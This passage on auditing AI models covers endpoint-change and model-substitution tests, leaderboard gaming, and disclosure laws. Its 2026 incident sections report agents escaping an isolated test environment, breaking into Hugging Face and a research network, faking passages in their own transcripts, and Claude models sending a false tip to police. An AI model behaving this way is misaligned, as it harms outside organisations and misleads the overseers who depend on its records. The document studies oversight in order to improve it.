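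The researchers found 37 suspected changes, 34 of which affected open-weight models. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints and one at xAI's 14, and tracked no endpoints run by Anthropic or Google. When they asked about some of the earlier changes, xAI and the hosting company Fireworks did not reply, while two other hosts, Lambda and Nebius, said they could not share details.

The method works only if the company returns probabilities, which 23% of reachable endpoints on OpenRouter did. A company can also make the method more expensive by requiring longer outputs. In September 2025 OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's answers. It looks for prompts on which a tiny change to the model greatly changes the output,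 then sends those prompts repeatedly. Its tests covered 131 endpoints at about a thirtieth of the cost of similar methods.

A service can also get worse while the weights stay the same. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* reports that in August 2025, a faulty update to the software that runs Anthropic's models reduced the quality of some of Claude Opus 4.1's answers for 56.5 hours. Anthropic acknowledges in *A postmortem of three recent issues* that the first complaints that month were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes a later case in which three changes to the company's programming tool caused the problem but did not affect the API, so tests of the API alone would have missed it.

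A single name in ChatGPT has also covered several models. Fortune (2025) reported that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, a router chose the model for each request. Later, ChatGPT sent emotionally or legally sensitive conversations to a more cautious model, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*. The Decoder reported that OpenAI eventually removed the router for free users and those on its $5 plan. While the router was in place, someone testing "GPT-5" in ChatGPT could not be sure that two answers came from the same model.

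### Which model is answering

A company that hosts a model might run a different one from the one it advertises. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists possible substitutes, including a smaller model from the same family, a compressed copy, a fine-tuned version and a different company's model. Most of these would save the host money, and a customer could hardly detect the substitution from a single answer.

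*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test of whether a service's answers match those of a trusted copy of the model. The auditor sends the same prompts to both many times, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. The test then checks whether answers from the two sources differ from each other more than answers from the same source do.

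The test compares two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same token. Its statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is:

MMD = average match within the trusted answers + average match within the service's answers − 2 × average match between the two sets

For example, suppose the trusted copy completes a sentence with "the cat sat" (A) and "the cat slept" (B), and the service completes it with "a dog sat" (C) and "a dog ran" (D). A and B match in two places, as do C and D. Of the four pairs that combine a trusted answer with one from the service, only A and C match, in one place. To check whether the result could be chance, the auditor regroups the four answers in every possible way and recalculates.

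| Grouping | Average match within each group | Average match between groups | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C, D (the real sources) | 2 and 2 | 0.25 | 2 + 2 − 0.5 = 3.5 |
| A, C and B, D | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 + 0 − 2 = −1 |
| A, D and B, C | 0 and 0 | 1.25 | 0 + 0 − 2.5 = −2.5 |

The real grouping gives the highest value, which suggests that the sources differ. But with only three possible groupings, this would happen a third of the time even if the sources were the same. Gao and colleagues therefore used about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts. When they compressed or watermarked models themselves, the test typically detected the change 77.4% of the time.

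They then tested 31 commercial endpoints that served four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Every endpoint they tested at Perplexity failed, and one of its models was about as far from Meta's original as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Liang discloses that he co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies in the audit, whose endpoints all passed. The code is public, so anyone can repeat the test.

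A failed test does not prove that a host cheated, because hosts choose their own settings for how random or repetitive answers may be, and these also change the text. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, examines audits that allow for such settings when a dishonest host swaps the model on only some requests. With 200 requests, an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test never caught a host that swapped the model on 10% of requests.

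The method in *API-TAIL* calculates how surprising each answer would be if it came from the advertised model, adjusts for shifts that affect all the answers, and counts the answers that are still unusually surprising. When another model supplied 10% of the answers, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 trials. It missed the substitution every time in one trial, where the substitute was the previous release of the advertised model.

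Both tests require the weights of the advertised model, so an outsider can check a company that hosts Llama but cannot check OpenAI's own service in the same way. The outsider could compare a closed model's answers on two services, or on one service at two dates, and find that they differ, but would not learn which set came from the model the company described.

Auditors can at least use a company's official service as a trusted reference when they check resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers. They audited three in depth, and 11 of 24 endpoints failed a check designed to recognise a model from its answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical questions correctly through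 Google's official API, but only about 37% through the three shadow services. Some published findings may therefore describe a different model from the one they name.

### Public test scores

A model can do well on a test because it saw the questions during training, a problem known as contamination. Suppose a model could answer 60% of a test's questions unaided but has memorised the answers to 30% of the test. It will get all the memorised questions right and 60% of the rest, for a score of 72%. Someone who sees only the score can't tell how much of it comes from memorisation.

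Anyone with the training data can search it for the test questions. Without the data, outsiders can reword the questions or write new ones, but a model may score lower on new questions only because they are harder. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the 13 companies assessed adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

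Training on similar questions can also raise a score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, fine-tuned a model on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. When these conversations made up 70% of the fine-tuning data, the model won 49.9% of comparisons on a related test, up from 23.5% with none, but it improved little on other tasks. OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the site's data because their models appeared in so many comparisons.

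Chatbot Arena's ranking was also selective, because the public did not see scores for model versions that companies decided not to release. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private versions of its models on the site before Llama 4's release. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta on the leaderboard.

A company that enters several versions of a model and reports only the best score can gain even if the versions are identical, because votes vary by chance. Suppose the typical error in a score is ten points. A company that enters ten identical models will report a score about 15 points too high on average, and one that enters 27 will report a score about 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them.

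LMArena, which runs the site, says in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores were within each other's margins of error. It also says that any company could test private models and that its policy had been public since March 2024. It estimates that a company would gain only about 11 points from 50 private tests, and that the gain would disappear as new votes arrived. Singh and colleagues had suggested a much larger effect, but their figure came from a simulation and depended on how much they assumed the versions would vary.

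LMArena is right that new votes correct for luck, but the public cannot learn from them how many versions a company tried, or whether it chose the one that best suited the site's voters. Arena's policy in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, still lets companies test several anonymous versions and see the results privately. When a company releases one of them, the site now marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Outsiders can also download the released version of an open-weight model and test it themselves.

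### Withdrawn models and hidden reasoning

Researchers cannot check a result by repeating the experiment once a company has withdrawn the model. Narayanan and Kapoor could correct the finding about prime numbers because OpenAI still offered both versions of GPT-4 that summer. They noted that OpenAI kept old versions available for only a few months. After that, a mistake in a published study of the model could remain uncorrected. A researcher who has downloaded an open-weight model can repeat the test years later.

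Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies often hide some of it. OpenAI has shown customers summaries since it released o1. Anthropic showed the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 but switched to summaries with Claude 4 that May. Google provided summaries for Gemini 2.5. DeepSeek's API returned R1's reasoning in full. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all the reasoning it writes.

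Hidden reasoning is a problem for billing as well as research, because customers usually pay for tokens they cannot see. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) proposes a way for outsiders to test how much reasoning effort a service used, without a trusted copy of the model. Safety researchers want to know whether a model considered cheating or noticed that it was in a test, and a summary of its reasoning may leave that out. Even the full reasoning text is imperfect evidence, since a model's explanation of an answer does not always match how it reached the answer.

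### Accounts, contracts and safe harbours

A researcher who looks for dangerous answers has to try to get round a model's safeguards, and companies' terms of use commonly forbid this. The company, which the research might embarrass, can then close the researcher's account or threaten to sue.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two voluntary promises. The first is a legal safe harbour, in which a company agrees not to take legal action against good-faith research that follows established rules for reporting security flaws. The second is a technical safe harbour, which protects the researcher's account. They insist that companies should not be the sole judges of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were at the time.

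In 2025 Longpre and others also proposed a standard form for flaw reports, company programmes to receive them, and a shared system to pass each report to every developer it might affect, since the same trick often works on several models.

Some companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders who report faults. Wan and colleagues found in 2025 that OpenAI disclosed enough about its bounty for AI faults to earn credit in their index, while Anthropic did not. A bounty is narrower than a safe harbour because the company decides which faults it covers. A researcher who studies something else, such as political bias, may get neither payment nor protection.

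Contracts also exclude researchers by location. People in China cannot use OpenAI's API directly, and OpenAI warns that it may suspend accounts used from unsupported countries. Zhang and colleagues found that most researchers who wrote the papers that relied on shadow APIs worked in places with such restrictions, including China. Rules about who may use a model have therefore made some research on it less reliable.

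### What a full release allows

The Olmo study of how a model memorises or forgets new information, which the Open Source Initiative praised, asked a question that no number of API requests could answer. A study like this needs several parts of a full release:

1. The researchers need the training dataset, so that they can search it and confirm that the information really is new to the model.
2. They need a checkpoint from partway through training and the code to continue from there, with the new text mixed into the data.
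3. They test the model at intervals to see when it picks up the information, and how much it still remembers after training moves on to other text.

Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model through an API, but those customers don't know what data the model was already trained on. If it answers a question correctly after fine-tuning, they can't be sure it learned the answer from their data. They also can't fine-tune a version from earlier in training to see whether it would have learned the answer more slowly.

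The researchers also needed computing power to continue the training. Olmo is much smaller than the best closed models, so the results may not fully apply to them. But a finding about how one model forgets still gives researchers a specific idea to test on others.

### How far black-box testing is enough

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes the best case for black-box tests. It argues that they provide direct evidence of how a system behaves in practice, which studying its code may not. They are also easy to repeat and work on any model design. The paper treats black-box access as the minimum for a useful audit and asks when auditors need more, so its position is closer to that of Casper and colleagues than the titles suggest.

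Two API studies have also detected faults without needing the host's permission. Gao and colleagues identified 11 endpoints that did not match Meta's weights, and Zhang and colleagues found problems that affect published research.

Access to weights alone would not have solved some of these problems. Chauvin and colleagues found most of their suspected changes in open-weight models. Customers had no warning of them, even though anyone could download the original model. Weights also don't show a company's router, filters or standing instructions, so anyone who wants to know how a chatbot treats its users has to test the chatbot itself.

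Companies give some outsiders more help than ordinary customers get. OpenAI, for example, had a network of outside experts who looked for faults in its models. But in January 2024 Casper and colleagues knew of no such programme that offered more than black-box access and limited documentation.

The access that researchers need therefore depends on the question.

| Question | What an outsider needs to answer it |
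|---|---|
| Does the service give a harmful or false answer to this request? | Ordinary access, and permission to test |
| Has the service changed since last month? | Regular requests; a record from the company to learn what changed |
| Is a host running the model it advertises? | The model's weights, or an official service to compare with |
| Does the model have a dangerous ability that it normally refuses to use? | The means to fine-tune it, with its safeguards off |
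| Did the model see the test questions in training? | The training data, or a trusted person who can search it |
| How many versions did the company test before it published a score? | The company's records, or the leaderboard's |
| Did a particular text cause the model to learn something? | Data, code, checkpoints and enough compute to train again |

A developer can grant most of this access without releasing the weights to the public. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could send their analyses to run on the company's computers, a form of structured access, or work in a secure room at its offices. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors already visit nuclear sites. Auditors might leak secrets, but so might employees, whom rival companies regularly try to hire. Casper and colleagues also want every audit report to state what access the auditors had. If auditors find nothing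 wrong after a few thousand requests, that is much weaker evidence than the same result from auditors who could fine-tune the model.

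## What outsiders learn about unreleased models and incidents

An auditor who works through an API can test only the models a company sells. Developers also use models internally before releasing them, or without ever releasing them, a practice researchers call internal deployment. Some of these models are more capable than any a customer can buy.

Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (17 April 2025) called internal deployment a "critical blind spot", because most debate concerned AI systems that the public uses. The report described two main dangers. A company might let a model with unintended aims do part of its AI research. Before any outsider had examined that model, it could affect how the company builds and tests later ones. A company might also use its models to speed up its research until it was far ahead of everyone else, while governments and rivals saw only its weaker products.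 Apollo Research found almost no governance of internal use that would guard against either danger.

AI developers have internal models that they don't release to the public. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed an incident involving GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model. It first called the more capable model "pre-release", but a week later explained that it was a research prototype never meant for release, so customers would never have had the chance to test it. Anthropic has also reported an incident with an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5.

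### How the 2026 incidents came out

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that the company was testing on hacking tasks escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face was the first to disclose the attack, on 16 July, but did not yet know whose model was responsible, according to Willison. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to trace the attack to its own agents on 20 July, and it announced the connection on 21 July.

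Other AI executives soon demanded more detail. On 24 July, Fortune noted that neither company had given the exact date of the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gave a fuller chronology on 26 August. In late May, a team at OpenAI had noticed agents communicating improperly and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not realise how significant this was.

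Hugging Face could raise the alarm because it was itself attacked. Between 13 and 19 July, the agents also broke further into OpenAI's research network, where no outsider could have noticed them. The public knows about that intrusion only because OpenAI chose to describe it.

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), dated 30 July, which reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did and wrote during a task) but missed a batch, which it found in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR, the organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic disclosed on 9 September. It then scanned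 481 million transcripts, reviewed 9.2 million of them more closely, and found nothing else as serious.

Some less serious cases became public. On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In July, one model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, whose site marked it as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

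| Incident | When it happened | When the company found it | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Main attack 8–13 July, with warning signs from May | 19–20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI |
| First three Anthropic incidents | During tests before release | In a review that ended in July | 30 July |
| Fourth Anthropic incident | January | August | 9 September |
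| False tip to Philadelphia police | July | About two months later, counting the time taken to report it | 9 October |

Where the dates are clear, most of the delay in disclosing incidents came from late detection. Anthropic took about seven months to find its fourth incident and at most six more weeks to publish it. OpenAI took 12 days from the start of the main attack to identify its own agents, and one more day to announce it. A rule requiring quick reporting would have shortened only the time between discovery and disclosure. The discovery dates come from the companies, and outsiders have had little chance to check them.

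Outside testers can sometimes report an incident themselves, so the public does not have to wait for the developer to find it. On 4 August, Britain's AISI disclosed that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during AISI's tests, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges.

Early accounts can also be wrong. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures. By September it judged the models' behaviour misaligned and thought it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed, a mistake it blamed on its haste to disclose. A quick notice followed by a slower investigation seems better than waiting for a complete account, provided the company corrects the notice as openly as it published it.

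### What METR saw at OpenAI

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, to examine the Hugging Face incident. Two METR employees and one from Redwood did the work. The parties agreed terms on 29 July, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes them in unusual detail.

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, after OpenAI invited them back twice in August. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full written reasoning. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another, and spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000.

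The return visits greatly improved the evidence. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR sampled 100 messages at random and found 15 about the attack, but could trace only three of those to an agent in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the set covered about 30% of the agents' activity. It then provided almost 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simpler search, some of which METR already had. When METR sampled another 100 messages, it matched 99 to agents in the enlarged set.

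METR had offered to publish with the smaller set if the report stated how incomplete the data was, and OpenAI had at first preferred that to a long search for more. A report based on the first visits would have missed most of the relevant activity. METR could measure the gap because it had the messages as well as the transcripts. An evaluator who receives only the records a company selects may be unable to tell what is missing.

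Several things remained beyond METR's reach:

- It could not query the main model involved. OpenAI had locked the model away and said its own researchers could not use it either.
- It could not search OpenAI's systems directly, though it could ask for more data.
- OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June to 13 July. This left out the first signs in May and the later break-in to OpenAI's own network.
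- The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident and its planned remedies. It also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, and whether it was part of a wider pattern.
- METR did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and did not check its claims.

Some transcripts were also missing short stretches, and agents had faked small passages in about 7% of them. The transcripts were so long that METR had AI models do much of the reading, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident. METR says these models had much worse judgement than human researchers and that it would have struggled to notice if they were misleading it.

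OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. METR's private version had more than 100 excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 to protect its intellectual property, and METR paraphrased some of the others. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

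### Staff as a source

Employees know about internal models and incidents that no outside evaluator has asked to see. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had made departing staff promise never to criticise the company or mention the promise itself. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman then apologised, and OpenAI released former employees from the promise unless the company had also promised not to criticise them.

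Confidentiality agreements remained. Unlike a promise not to criticise, which stops a former employee from calling a company reckless, they may allow the accusation but stop the employee from giving the evidence for it.

In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter that became known as "A Right to Warn". They said confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. They asked companies to let staff take concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and not to punish people who went public after those channels had failed.

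Platformer complained that the signatories offered few details. Their vagueness fits what they said about confidentiality, but it left readers little to check. The same is true of some later warnings. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that important staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the departing researcher's view. They evidently felt able to speak about danger in general, but disclosing a particular test result or incident carries more risk, even where whistleblower laws give some protection.

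In 2024, OpenAI fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said he had shown outside researchers a planning document for comment, after removing what he thought was sensitive.

At the start of October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three more researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported on 2 October that some material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

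On 9 October, OpenAI said "a thorough investigation" had found that the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust, said its work required a high degree of trust, and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what information was involved.

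The researchers had given their account the day before, in a public letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job and that he had received no further details. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The researchers warned in the letter that the company's statements about the case had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly.

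The two accounts conflict over motive, but much of what each says could still be true. Someone can break a rule on sensitive information while doing safety work in good faith, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. To judge between the accounts, an outsider would need to see the policy, the messages and records of how OpenAI treated similar breaches by other staff. OpenAI may have legal or privacy reasons to withhold some of this material, but a neutral reviewer could read it in confidence.

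The case also affects outside evaluators, whoever is right. METR relied on OpenAI researchers to explain how the company had assembled its data. An employee who isn't sure what they could be fired for saying will probably give shorter answers.

### Whether invited evaluators are independent

The case for calling METR independent begins with its access to 1,300 transcripts of an unreleased model's reasoning, which no customer could have obtained. An investigator without OpenAI's cooperation would have had to rely on what Hugging Face could see. METR also published the limits of its work, so readers can discount the findings accordingly. Its report contradicted part of OpenAI's first explanation, given in July, that the models had attacked Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. METR concluded that they did so mainly to learn how the test was scored.

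METR has also publicly criticized a company that invited it. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, and found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Four months later, Anthropic announced an agreement that gave METR wide access to Anthropic's incidents. This is evidence against the idea that companies shut out anyone who disagrees with them, though one case doesn't prove that evaluators can criticize companies without losing access.

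Preparing for an outside inquiry can itself help a developer find incidents. Anthropic might have taken much longer to find its January incident if it had not been gathering transcripts for METR.

The main objection is that OpenAI controlled much of the investigation. It decided to invite METR, set the dates and could remove information from the report. Both sides agreed on the seven questions, though OpenAI added the one about whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. A company could keep an honest evaluator away from its worst failures by leaving them out of scope. It could also invite evaluators only when it expects to come out well, so the public would see no reports on the other cases.

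METR provides some of the best evidence for this side. It explains in a footnote that it depends on good relations with companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. These concerns "impacted judgment calls we made" in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. METR stands by its substantive conclusions, but readers cannot know how the report would have differed without these concerns.

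On this evidence, METR's answers deserve considerable trust, but its investigation was not independent in the way an air crash inquiry is. The US National Transportation Safety Board asks airlines and manufacturers for technical help but decides for itself what to investigate and publish. An investigator can cooperate with a company and still be independent, but its independence is much harder to defend if the company controls the questions and the final text.

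Better terms could remove most of the doubt.

| Term | METR's investigation at OpenAI | What independence would require |
|---|---|---|
| Start | OpenAI chose to invite METR | An agreement made in advance, under which any incident above a set severity starts an investigation |
| Scope | OpenAI set the dates; both sides agreed the questions | The evaluator sets the scope and can follow evidence beyond it |
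| Records | OpenAI selected them; METR could ask for more | The evaluator can search the company's records, or at least test whether a selection is complete |
| Model | No access to the main model | Supervised experiments on the model |
| Staff | METR asked to interview researchers | Written permission to share confidential information, and protection from punishment for doing so |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information | The company can remove only agreed kinds of information, and a neutral third party settles disputes |

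Some redactions would still be reasonable, such as the details of an unfixed security flaw. But someone other than the company under investigation should decide which redactions are reasonable.

Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closer to these terms in some respects. Anthropic says the agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. It initially runs for eight weeks, compared with six days on site at OpenAI. Both sides must agree to any extension, although Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

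The Decoder reports METR as saying that a full investigation could take weeks or months and would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs. METR accepts that a narrower inquiry can establish basic facts sooner, so OpenAI's restricted scope was defensible as a first stage. An investigator whom OpenAI cannot overrule still needs to examine the questions left out, including how the behaviour arose and whether the safeguards were adequate.

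## How much developers disclose, and what the law now requires

METR could study OpenAI's agents only because OpenAI invited it. Most of what the public knows about frontier developers depends on similar decisions by the companies. Whether governments should require more disclosure depends partly on how much developers disclose voluntarily.

The best measure of how much developers disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a survey that researchers at Stanford and other universities have published three times. The average score out of 100 was 37 in October 2023, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024). It rose to 58 in May 2024 and fell to 41 in December 2025, in what appears to be the latest edition.

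### How the Index works

The Index has 100 indicators, each a one-point question about a company and its flagship model. In 2025, 34 covered what goes into a model (such as data, labour and computing), 30 covered the model and its release, and 36 covered what happens once people use it.

One indicator covers the type and amount of the main hardware a company used to build its model. In 2024 Meta answered "16000 NVIDIA A100s", which gives both. For Llama 4 it reported 7.38 million hours of computing on H100 chips, which gives the type but not the number of chips. That total could come from 16,000 chips running for 19 days or 1,000 running for ten months. Wan and colleagues therefore count the second answer as a step backwards.

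A company can also disclose less detail without lowering its score. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported 768 Nvidia chips and 2,048 Google chips in 2024. In 2025 it reported "about 1,500 processors", roughly 60% of them Nvidia's, and its score for the indicator stayed the same.

The method has changed with each edition. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves and let companies dispute the scores. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, which could include facts the companies had never published. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which explains much of that year's rise in scores.

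Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that only seven of the 23 companies contacted (30%) agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. One company that refused said it was too busy, and another said it did not consider itself an AI developer. The researchers wrote reports for six important companies that had not submitted one, and used an AI agent to search for anything they had missed.

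Two researchers then scored every answer separately. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the other cases by discussion. Companies could reply to their first scores, and by the end of this stage the average score had risen by almost ten points.

The researchers award a point when a company makes a sufficiently specific statement, but they do not audit whether it is true. They sometimes also award one when a company explains that it lacks the information and names who has it, such as a cloud provider.

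### The 2025 results

| Company | Flagship model's weights | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Downloadable | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | Closed | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Downloadable | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | Closed | 51 | 46 |
| Google | Closed | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | Closed | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | Closed | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | Downloadable | Not scored | 32 |
| Meta | Downloadable | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | Downloadable | Not scored | 26 |
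| Mistral | Closed | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | Closed | Not scored | 14 |
| xAI | Closed | Not scored | 14 |

The fall from 58 to 41 makes the decline look larger than it was. The nine companies scored in both years averaged about 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025, a fall of six points. Most of the remaining difference arose because four newcomers, which averaged 21.5, replaced five companies that had averaged more than 60.

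Harder questions explain some of the six-point fall too. Only nine indicators stayed the same in 2025. Another 55 were new, and the researchers made the other 36 by revising, splitting or merging older ones. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point for a broad description of what its model could do, such as generating text. It now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. Measuring how much of the fall comes from such changes would require scoring the 2025 answers against the 2024 questions.

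Mistral's 37-point drop is especially hard to interpret because the company had submitted its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its flagship had changed from a downloadable model to a closed one. Reports that the researchers prepared scored about half as high as those from companies, partly because companies can reveal facts that no search would find.

Some companies did withdraw information, however. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data and the energy it used for training. Meta published a detailed paper on Llama 3.1 but no technical report for Llama 4. These cases, and the companies' reluctance to take part, are better evidence of a decline than the averages.

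### What companies keep to themselves

Companies earned only 15% of the available points for basic properties of their training data, such as its size and mix of languages. They earned 26% for computing and 25% for data on how people use their models. They earned 69% for release information and 69% for rules on acceptable use, documents that lawyers and customers need anyway.

Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the main facts about the environmental impact of training. Twelve published results from tests of their model's abilities, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and reported the results at release. Good scores on ability tests help companies sell their models, whereas disclosing a risk could help someone sue them.

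Lawsuits also discourage developers from disclosing information about their training data, because a list of sources may give future plaintiffs evidence. Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. It told the researchers that it withheld information on 27 indicators to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property.

IBM and Writer were the only companies to disclose what their models cost. IBM estimated that one version of Granite cost $10 million, including $4 million for data processing and $2 million for the final pre-training run. If other developers' costs are divided similarly, a figure for the final run alone, like the one DeepSeek gave for R1's base model, could leave out most of the cost.

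Publishing weights and disclosing facts are separate choices. Among developers that release weights, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Writer, which keeps its model closed, scored 72. Developers with downloadable flagship models averaged 50 and those with closed ones averaged 35, but without IBM the average for downloadable models falls to 39.

### Whether voluntary disclosure is enough

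IBM's score is the best evidence that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business. But Granite is not a frontier model, and IBM sells it to companies that want assurances about data and legal risk before they buy. Writer and AI21 Labs also sell mainly to businesses. Market pressure seems to lead companies to disclose more when customers have the expertise and bargaining power to ask for documents.

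It works less well for people who use a free chatbot, and hardly at all for non-customers, such as a novelist whose books may be in the training data. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to seek a high one.

Frontier developers can still disclose important information when it suits them. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published a record of its base models' pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. Perplexity expresses the average loss as an equivalent number of equally likely choices. A model that gives two correct tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4 has an average loss of 1.04 and a perplexity of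 about 2.8.

METR calculated from OpenAI's figures that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The figures are valuable evidence about the pace of progress, and customers could not have obtained them through an API. But outsiders cannot repeat the test because OpenAI ran it on its private code.

OpenAI's reason for publishing became clearer on 30 November, when Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to AI's abilities and suggested using perplexity to measure them. Anthropic published its own figures on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

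Both companies published during an argument over how to limit AI development, and each used its figures to support its position. Without this rivalry, the public would not have had those facts. Rivalry is unlikely to lead to similar disclosures about data workers' pay or energy use, because no frontier developer would strengthen its case by raising either subject.

### What the laws require

| Rule | Who it applies to | What the public gets | What officials get | Maximum penalty |
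|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies offering general-purpose models in the EU, with more duties for the most powerful models | A summary of training content | Technical documents; for the most powerful models, risk assessments and serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI that Californians can use | A summary of training datasets | Nothing further | None of its own |
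| California's SB 53 | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Critical safety incidents; summaries of risks from internal use | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, from January 2027 | A safety framework | Safety incidents | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
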